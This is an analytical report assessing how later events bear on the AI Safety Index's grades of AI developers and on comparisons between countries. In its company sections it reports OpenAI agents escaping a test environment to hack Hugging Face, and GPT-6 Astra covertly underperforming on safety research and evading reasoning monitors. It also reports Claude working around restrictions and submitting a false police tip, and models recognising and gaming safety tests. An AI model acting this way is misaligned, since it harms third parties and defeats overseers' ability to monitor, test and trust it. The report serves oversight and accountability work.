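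The number of incidents at each company is a poor test of the grades, because it also depends on how capable the company's models are and how much people use them. Lawsuits are a poor test too, since many concern events before June. The best grade was only a C+, so a serious failure at a leading company does not contradict the Index.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had the most serious known incident of the period. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it began on 9 July, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents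 took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised.

OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. This fits the Index fairly well. OpenAI had received a D+ in Existential Safety, which covers monitoring of models inside the company, and the Future of Life Institute had criticised it for letting its own teams use a model before outside testers had finished.

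OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state that, apart from redactions noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But METR had said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company had still not disclosed everything.

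OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't say in this comparison whether Astra's safeguards were also off, so they may account for some of the improvement.

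In November, OpenAI reported a different problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), which found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Astra had passed a test based on the last incident and then failed in a way that the test did not cover. OpenAI had already disclosed in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when instructed to, although it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

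Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Stuart Russell's charge that companies plan to release demonstrably unsafe systems did not hold in this case.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the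 police objected to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Reviewers had criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but it made both of these changes without waiting for competitors to slow down.

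The delay shows that a company can be more cautious than its framework requires, but it doesn't restore that promise. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic remains free to decide differently next time. The practical effect may be small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

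### xAI, Meta and Mistral

Most of the bad news about xAI since June concerns earlier conduct. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a former engineer sued the company in June, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. The engineer, Devin Kim, had left in September 2025. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he alleged xAI had neglected safety while developing Grok, and that he worried the model could spread information about weapons of mass destruction.

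The Index had already given xAI an F for governance. If Kim's account is true, the suit supports that grade with evidence the reviewers did not have. The later lawsuits about Grok's sexualised images are weaker support, because the reviewers already knew about the images.

Virginia and Oregon filed two of those lawsuits on 23 November. Virginia's attorney general alleged that xAI had removed standard safeguards to attract users and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replied through its AI subsidiary that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when people misused the tool. New Mexico has also sued, alleging violations of its consumer protection laws (Willis (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). Grok's image tools became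 available to all users in December 2025, six months before the Index's cut-off.

The best new evidence in xAI's favour is Grok 4.7, released in September. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the model has new safeguards and that SpaceX says it set records for blocking malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. That would be a real change for a company that received an F in Current Harms. However, the Index uses neither of the two benchmarks, LatchBio and HackerBench, and blocking malicious requests doesn't show how a company treats an employee who objects to a release.

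The grades for Meta and Mistral remain untested because none of the main incidents or delays described here involves either company. In May, Meta gave METR its most capable internal model and extensive non-public information for a study of AI agents used inside companies. This fits Meta's improved grade, but it happened before the cut-off, so it can't show whether the grade predicted what Meta did afterwards. Mistral did not take part in the study.

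### Changes at Chinese developers

Z.ai said on 14 August that it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. The two companies can keep this restriction for as long as they want, whereas Z.ai gave up control of GLM-5.3 when it released the weights.

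AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that, before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its training to limit what the model could do. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures, so its failure rate was twice as high.

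This approach suits an open-weight model better than guardrails do, because a user can switch off a filter but would have to teach the model the missing skills. Even so, K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor, so the measures only slowed its improvement. And the measures concerned cyberattacks, whereas *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) had reported a safety weakness in biology a month earlier.

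Regulation may have influenced Moonshot. The week before its announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, concluded that the controls would not end the release of open weights, but a developer could still have good reason to show that its weights were not a hacking tool.

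ByteDance's change is the least tested. Its research unit, Seed, has created an Alignment & Preparedness team and begun recruiting ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier model teams and said it would seek independent testing. The computing power, if Seed provides it, will matter more than the ten jobs because safety researchers need it to run experiments on large models.

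DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro. Concordia worked only through the model's API, the interface that software uses to send it requests, so it learned much less about DeepSeek's internal practices than METR's team could learn at OpenAI. Concordia also found that V4 Pro often detected that it was being tested on a benchmark about resisting shutdown, which makes those results harder to interpret.

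### Which grades would change

The Index's indicators suggest where each event would count, although a new panel might weigh them differently.

| Company | Event | Domains affected | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Existential Safety, Current Harms | Lower |
| OpenAI | Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Risk Assessment | Slightly higher |
| OpenAI | Report on poor safety research | Existential Safety, Information Sharing | Lower in the first, higher in the second |
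| Anthropic | Unintended actions on websites | Existential Safety, Current Harms | Slightly lower |
| Anthropic | Delayed training and paused releases | Existential Safety | Higher |
| xAI | Lawsuits | Governance, Current Harms | None, since both are already an F |
| xAI | Grok 4.7's safeguards | Current Harms | Higher if the Index's benchmarks confirm them |
| Z.ai | Tests and delay of GLM-5.3 | Risk Assessment | Higher |
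| DeepSeek | Commissioned assessment | Risk Assessment | Higher, but limited because it came after release |
| Moonshot, ByteDance | Cyber limits; new safety team | None | None, because the Index does not grade them |

Z.ai's F in Risk Assessment is the clearest case for a higher grade. If Z.ai returned to the D+ it received in that domain in winter 2025, its overall score would rise from 0.88 to at most 1.10, which is a D and still below Meta's 1.32. To overtake Meta through this domain alone, Z.ai would need about a B-, which is higher than any company received. DeepSeek would need about a C- in Risk Assessment to move from an F to a D- overall.

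OpenAI's second place is less secure. Its lead over Google DeepMind is 0.27, equivalent to about 1.6 grade points in a single domain. OpenAI would fall behind if its grade dropped from a C to an F in Current Harms, or by about one full letter in each of two domains. In either case, it would still be well ahead of Meta.

### Why incident counts cannot rank companies

A simple count of these incidents is a poor measure of carelessness, and it would make OpenAI and Anthropic look the worst. An incident is counted only if a model is capable enough to cause it, someone notices it and someone makes it public. Careful companies are likely to do better at noticing and publishing incidents, which raises their counts.

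Suppose two firms each run a million agent sessions a year. The careful firm's agents seriously misbehave in one session in 10,000, and the careless firm's in four. The careful firm also monitors its agents better and publishes more of what it finds:

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 400 |
| Share the firm notices | 60% | 5% |
| Incidents noticed | 60 | 20 |
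| Share of those it publishes | 50% | 10% |
| Incidents published | 30 | 2 |

The careful firm has a quarter as many incidents as the other firm but publishes fifteen times as many. If its model is also more capable and people use it four times as much, both firms will have 400 incidents, of which the careful firm will publish 120 and the other firm 2.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied the models and non-public information for the study, so a ranking based on that count would largely penalise companies for taking part. Differences in capability also make incident counts hard to compare. CAISI found the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones, and a weaker agent may fail to break out of a test environment only because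 it lacks the ability.

Counting only incidents that outsiders discover would remove some of the bias. Hugging Face would have noticed the attack however secretive OpenAI was. But such incidents are rare, so luck strongly affects the count. If outsiders discover 1% of the incidents in the example, they will find on average one at the careful firm and four at the careless firm. Assuming the discoveries are independent, the careless firm will still look at least as good as the careful one about one year in eight.

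This bias could affect the Index itself through its new indicator on major safety incidents. Reviewers can correct for it by looking at how a company responded, as they did when they credited Alibaba for its handling of the ROME incident. Useful questions include who found the problem, how long that took and what the company changed afterwards. By these measures, OpenAI did badly at noticing the Hugging Face attack but better at investigating it. AsiaOne reported that it was also outsiders who found that one of DeepSeek's newer models could exploit gaps in monitoring.

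### How far the record supports the ranking

The record moderately supports placing OpenAI and Anthropic above xAI. Both reported failures that outsiders might never have found, and both held back models or training for safety reasons. xAI's new safeguards are an improvement, but they reveal less about how the company handles bad news. This comparison, like the Index, still favours companies that publish a lot.

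The case for placing Anthropic above OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI's incident was far more serious, and Anthropic slowed its work without an incident forcing it to. But one large incident could be bad luck, and Anthropic's monitoring also failed, since the company took two months to detect and report the false police tip.

Some of the lower-ranked companies' grades are out of date. Z.ai, which has an F in Risk Assessment, has tested a model for dangerous capabilities and delayed releasing its weights as a result. DeepSeek has also done more than its F in that domain suggests. Updated grades would probably not put either company above Meta, but they could easily change the order among Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI, whose overall scores are within a quarter of a point of each other.

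The events support the Index's low grades better than they support its exact ranking. The reviewers had concluded that even the leading companies lacked an adequate plan for controlling very advanced AI. Within weeks of the cut-off, hundreds of agents at the second-ranked company were attacking another business without the company's knowledge.

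## How far the evidence gaps limit comparison between countries

Later events are a fair check on the grades of OpenAI and Anthropic, because both publish a good deal about their own failures. They are a much weaker check on the grades of developers that publish little, including Mistral and all three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index. A low grade for one of these developers could mean that its safety work is careless, or that the work is careful but nobody outside the company has seen it.

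### The assessments side by side

The last three columns give the developers that each assessment covers in each region, with their results.

| Assessment | What it measures | Evidence | Who runs or pays for it | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Disclosure, conduct and model behaviour | Documents, press reports, survey, benchmarks | The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI laws | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C, Meta D+, xAI F | Mistral F | Z.ai D-, Alibaba D-, DeepSeek F |
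| SaferAI's scores, by Stelling and colleagues | Content of safety frameworks | Text of the frameworks | SaferAI, a nonprofit funded by donors | Nine companies, 11% to 34% | None covered | None covered |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure, mostly on subjects other than safety | Public documents and companies' own reports | University researchers | Nine companies, 14 to 95 out of 100 | Mistral 18 | DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 |
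| SemiAnalysis's count | Published safety results | Documents for 857 releases | SemiAnalysis, a research firm | None covered | None covered | Nine companies, results for 3.6% of releases |
| Concordia AI's reports on China | Rules, research and industry practice | Laws, standards, papers, company statements | Concordia, which also sells consulting | None covered | None covered | No grades; growing research, no binding rule on frontier risks |
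| Concordia's risk monitor (2025 results) | Model capability and safety | Benchmarks | Concordia | GPT and Claude low risk; Grok's loss-of-control risk rising | None singled out | DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax mostly rose, then fell; Tencent's biological risk rising |
| Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro | Model capability and safety | Tests through the API | DeepSeek | One OpenAI model, for comparison | None covered | DeepSeek less capable than the leaders but weak under attack |
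| American and British government tests | Model capability and safety | Public and private tests | The two governments | OpenAI and Anthropic more capable, with stronger safeguards | None covered | DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot behind in capability; DeepSeek much easier to misuse |
| CAICT's test of coding models | Resistance to misuse | Tests of 15 models | A think tank under China's industry ministry | None covered | None covered | Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek; 11 of 15 models medium or high risk |

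Only the two indexes have results for all three regions, and in both, Mistral is the only European developer. Four of the nine assessments have results for just one region, so they can't support a comparison by themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always rank ahead of other developers where the assessments overlap. The document-based assessments also consistently show that Chinese developers publish little about safety. Results for Google DeepMind conflict, since it ranks third in the AI Safety Index but scores barely higher than DeepSeek on risks and mitigations in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Alibaba's results conflict even more, since it scored zero on risks and mitigations but had the best HELM Safety score.

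The agreement is weaker confirmation than one might expect from nine assessments. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's criteria, and both rely heavily on the same public documents as the two counts of disclosures. If a company tested a model privately, all four would probably miss it.

Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem, but some models can recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American models. If models behave better when they recognise a test, earlier comparisons may have overstated the safety of American models more than that of Chinese ones, and newer comparisons may overstate both.

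### What silence does to a grade

DeepSeek's grades show how much can depend on how reviewers treat missing evidence. It received a D- in Current Harms, where reviewers had benchmark scores for its model, and another in Information Sharing, where they were grading its public record itself. It received an F in each of the other four domains, where reviewers had little evidence.

If the four Fs are right, DeepSeek's six letter grades average (0.7 + 0.7) / 6 = 0.23, counting each of its two D- grades as 0.7 and each F as 0. Its official score of 0.47 is higher because the letters leave out fractions of a grade.

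Now suppose DeepSeek's private practices would earn the highest grade any company in the Index received in each of those four domains: a C+ in Risk Assessment, a B- in Safety Frameworks, a D+ in Existential Safety and a B in Governance. Its average would be (0.7 + 0.7 + 2.3 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0) / 6 = 1.78, still below Google DeepMind's letter-grade average of 1.95.

This assumption is very generous to DeepSeek. Anthropic has or shares the best letter grade in all four domains, so DeepSeek would have to match Anthropic in everything DeepSeek doesn't publish. Rounding makes little difference. If the institute always rounds down, DeepSeek would reach at most 1.99 with Anthropic's exact scores in those domains, compared with Google DeepMind's official 2.01.

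The calculation gives a range but doesn't show where in that range DeepSeek belongs. The top of the range, 1.78, isn't a strict maximum, since a company could in principle be better than any the Index has graded. With an A in all four domains, DeepSeek would average 2.90. Still, the range shows which comparisons are uncertain. Meta's letter grades average 1.05, so whether DeepSeek is really behind Meta depends on evidence that outsiders don't have. DeepSeek's place behind Google DeepMind is much more certain.

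The other companies without a framework have similar ranges:

| Company | Average of its published letters | With the best grade in all four domains | The same, but with its actual grade for Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Alibaba | 0.68 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 1.67 | 1.22 |

If they received the best grade in all four domains, Z.ai and Alibaba would overtake Google DeepMind. The last column is fairer, though, because it keeps the actual grade for the domain that covers published frameworks. The institute found no published framework at any of these four companies. One of them may have an internal document, but outsiders can't hold a company to commitments they haven't seen. With that grade kept, all four companies stay below Google DeepMind, although any of them could still be ahead of Meta.

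Even the last column lists too much as unknown. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no external testing before release, so its F in Risk Assessment is based partly on its own answer. It is also known that none of the four has published a whistleblowing policy, and anyone can read the research on controlling advanced AI that a company publishes. The unknowns are mainly private testing, the monitoring of models inside the company, and internal rules about who can stop a release.

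### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The Future of Life Institute has to take company reports on trust, and it rarely has any report on the security of model weights. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. But a company can carefully test whether its model could break into other people's computers and still protect its own computers badly. SaferAI scores weight security, but only from what companies have written about it.

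Unchecked claims and undisclosed precautions probably both make the American companies' lead look larger than it is, though nobody can say by how much. Reviewers may grade a company too high if it exaggerates its precautions, and the leading American companies have made by far the most claims. Reviewers may also grade a company too low because it keeps its precautions private, which is more likely to affect the Chinese companies and Mistral.

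Missing evidence can also help a company, because a disputed allegation is harder to grade than a public contract, even if the underlying conduct is worse. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba face American allegations that they have supported the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny. Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, whose work for the Pentagon is well known.

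Outside testers can verify some claims, but developers often pay them. DeepSeek has such an arrangement with Concordia, and the institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also pay some of their external testers.

### Unanswered surveys

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have never answered the institute's survey, although Mistral has had only one chance to do so. xAI answered earlier editions and then stopped. In 2026, four of the five American companies replied, compared with one of the three Chinese companies and no European company. The survey therefore adds the most evidence about American companies, which already publish more than the others.

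Survey replies can affect a company's grade. Google DeepMind and Meta have not published whistleblowing policies, but reviewers could give them some credit for what they shared in the survey and for related measures, such as an anonymous hotline. They received a C- and a D+ in Governance. A company that had the same internal rules but ignored the survey would have received less credit. Z.ai answered the survey and still received an F in Governance, so a reply doesn't guarantee a good grade.

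A company may also have reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to safety. Axios points out that the panel includes several researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. A company that expects a bad grade whatever it writes has little reason to answer 35 questions. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, takes the growing number of replies as a sign that companies care. He may be right about those that replied, but silence doesn't show that a company doesn't care.

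### Results that regulators hold

Publishing the security assessments that Chinese regulators hold would only partly fill the gap. Most of the material probably concerns prohibited content and similar matters, so it would add little to a grade for testing biological or cyber risks.

Raters also have to decide how much credit a company deserves for the regulation it faces. American companies often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies often face draft laws and standards that are not yet in force. The institute tells its reviewers that it is unclear whether companies are more likely to honour voluntary commitments or draft rules. It leaves the judgement to each reviewer, so two reviewers could reasonably give the same Chinese company different grades.

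Governments might be able to share results without publishing them. At the Shanghai conference in July, Alvin Wang Graylin heard a proposal for countries to use shared test suites, recognise each other's tests, and classify and report incidents in the same way (Graylin and colleagues describe the proposal). Chinese participants told him they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

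### Sources in Chinese

A rater who doesn't read Chinese depends on a few intermediaries. CAICT's November 2025 report on AI safety, for example, reached many English speakers through Concordia's newsletter and a translation in ChinAI. Company announcements, court cases and local news stories are less likely to be translated than a major report from a government think tank.

A company's grade will be too low if raters overlook a Chinese document about its safety tests, and too high if they overlook a Chinese lawsuit or a report of harm. These errors may help explain why the gap between American and Chinese companies' grades is wide in Risk Assessment but narrow in Current Harms.

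### Companies missing from the Index

The Index grades only three of the nine Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis counted. Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent are the most obvious omissions. Moonshot makes one of China's most capable models, Kimi K3, which got further in a simulated cyberattack than Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The grades these companies would receive are hard to guess. For example, external testing before release counts in Tencent's favour, but Concordia's earlier finding on biological risk counts against it.

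The omissions are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the American companies' average of 1.78 and the Chinese companies' average of 0.74. If the Index added Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent, the three would have to average 2.82, more than Anthropic's score, to raise the Chinese average to the American one. If all three matched Meta's 1.32, the Chinese average would rise only to 1.03. Adding Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia might well lower the American average, because although all three have published frameworks, each scored lower with SaferAI than the four highest-ranked American companies in the Index.

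### From companies to countries

The European average is Mistral's score alone, and it depends on how raters assign nationality. If Google DeepMind counted as European because its headquarters are in London, the European average would rise from 0.33 to 1.17, well above the Chinese average, while the American average would fall only from 1.78 to 1.73.

The grades of the three Chinese companies in the Index are not independent of one another as evidence about the country. The institute writes of each company that "its rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". If so, the three grades partly measure the same thing, China's rules, and using them as evidence that Chinese companies are careless by nature would be circular.

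Developers from different countries also differ in their models' capabilities, how they release them, and their finances. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have some of the most capable models in the world and run their flagships on servers they control. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have less capable models and release the weights. Graylin reports that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and that DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model. A company in that position may have fewer people available for safety work, whatever its managers think of the risks.

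The Index has no Chinese company as capable as Anthropic and no American company under chip restrictions, so nobody can use it to isolate the effect of country. The closest matches show no disadvantage in being Chinese. Mistral scored lower than DeepSeek and Z.ai, which also release their weights and are also behind the frontier. xAI scored lower than Alibaba, whose AI business, like xAI, belongs to a much larger company. These few pairs can't prove that nationality has no effect, but they make it hard to argue that it explains most of the gap in scores.

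Limited computing power is a more direct link between a company's country and its safety work. According to Graylin, people in the industry put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading international ones, and engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware. Some of his Chinese contacts argued that American export restrictions leave fewer resources for safety testing. If they are right, part of the gap between the countries reflects American policy.

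A shortage of chips would explain some failings better than others. A company short of chips might well cut back on long tests with AI agents or on repeated attempts to break a model's safeguards. But writing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy takes hardly any computing power. Mistral and xAI also failed, although neither faces the restrictions that apply to Chinese companies.

### Whether silence is itself unsafe

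So far, a company's silence has counted mainly as missing information about its conduct. It can be argued instead that withholding evidence is itself unsafe, because outsiders then can't check it. A dangerous model can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and they have little reason to rely on tests that only the developer has seen. Outside checks also find problems. For example, Concordia found that V4 Pro's safety scores fell sharply under attack, which a user could not have learned from a general promise to test rigorously.

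If raters ignored missing results, a company with bad results would do better to hide them than to publish them. OpenAI's frank survey answer has already drawn criticism, and treating silent companies as if they might be excellent would further discourage such honesty.

Not publishing test results can sometimes also be evidence that they are poor. A company with excellent results gains from publishing them. The next-best company then has a reason to publish too, because readers will otherwise group it with the worst. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it continues to the end, only the companies with the worst results don't publish.

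The argument holds only if publishing carries little risk and readers reward it. Both conditions are doubtful for Chinese developers. Chinese regulators ask for private filings, and a company that announced how good its model was at hacking might attract export controls from Beijing or sanctions from Washington. Graylin's contacts asked for removal from American restriction lists more often than anything else, so the fear of sanctions is probably real. A Chinese company's silence is therefore weaker evidence of bad results than silence from an American competitor, which has more to gain from publishing.

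Mistral, which develops open-weight models, told Axios that "open, independently scrutinized models" are a check on the power of a few companies. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, but they can't tell from the weights whether the developer tested for dangerous capabilities before release.

Some secrecy is also justified. A detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous, as noted in the Seoul commitments. This is a good reason to leave out the details of a test, but not to conceal whether the test took place, who ran it and whether the result affected the release.

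The case for penalising silence is therefore strong, but the Index can penalise the same silence several times. When DeepSeek publishes no tests or policies, it can lose marks in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Governance and Information Sharing, and its failure to answer the survey counts as a separate indicator. A clearer method would grade disclosure separately and give a range of possible grades for conduct that outsiders can't see. DeepSeek's overall grade would then range from F to D+, depending on what it does in private, if its Safety Frameworks grade stayed at F.
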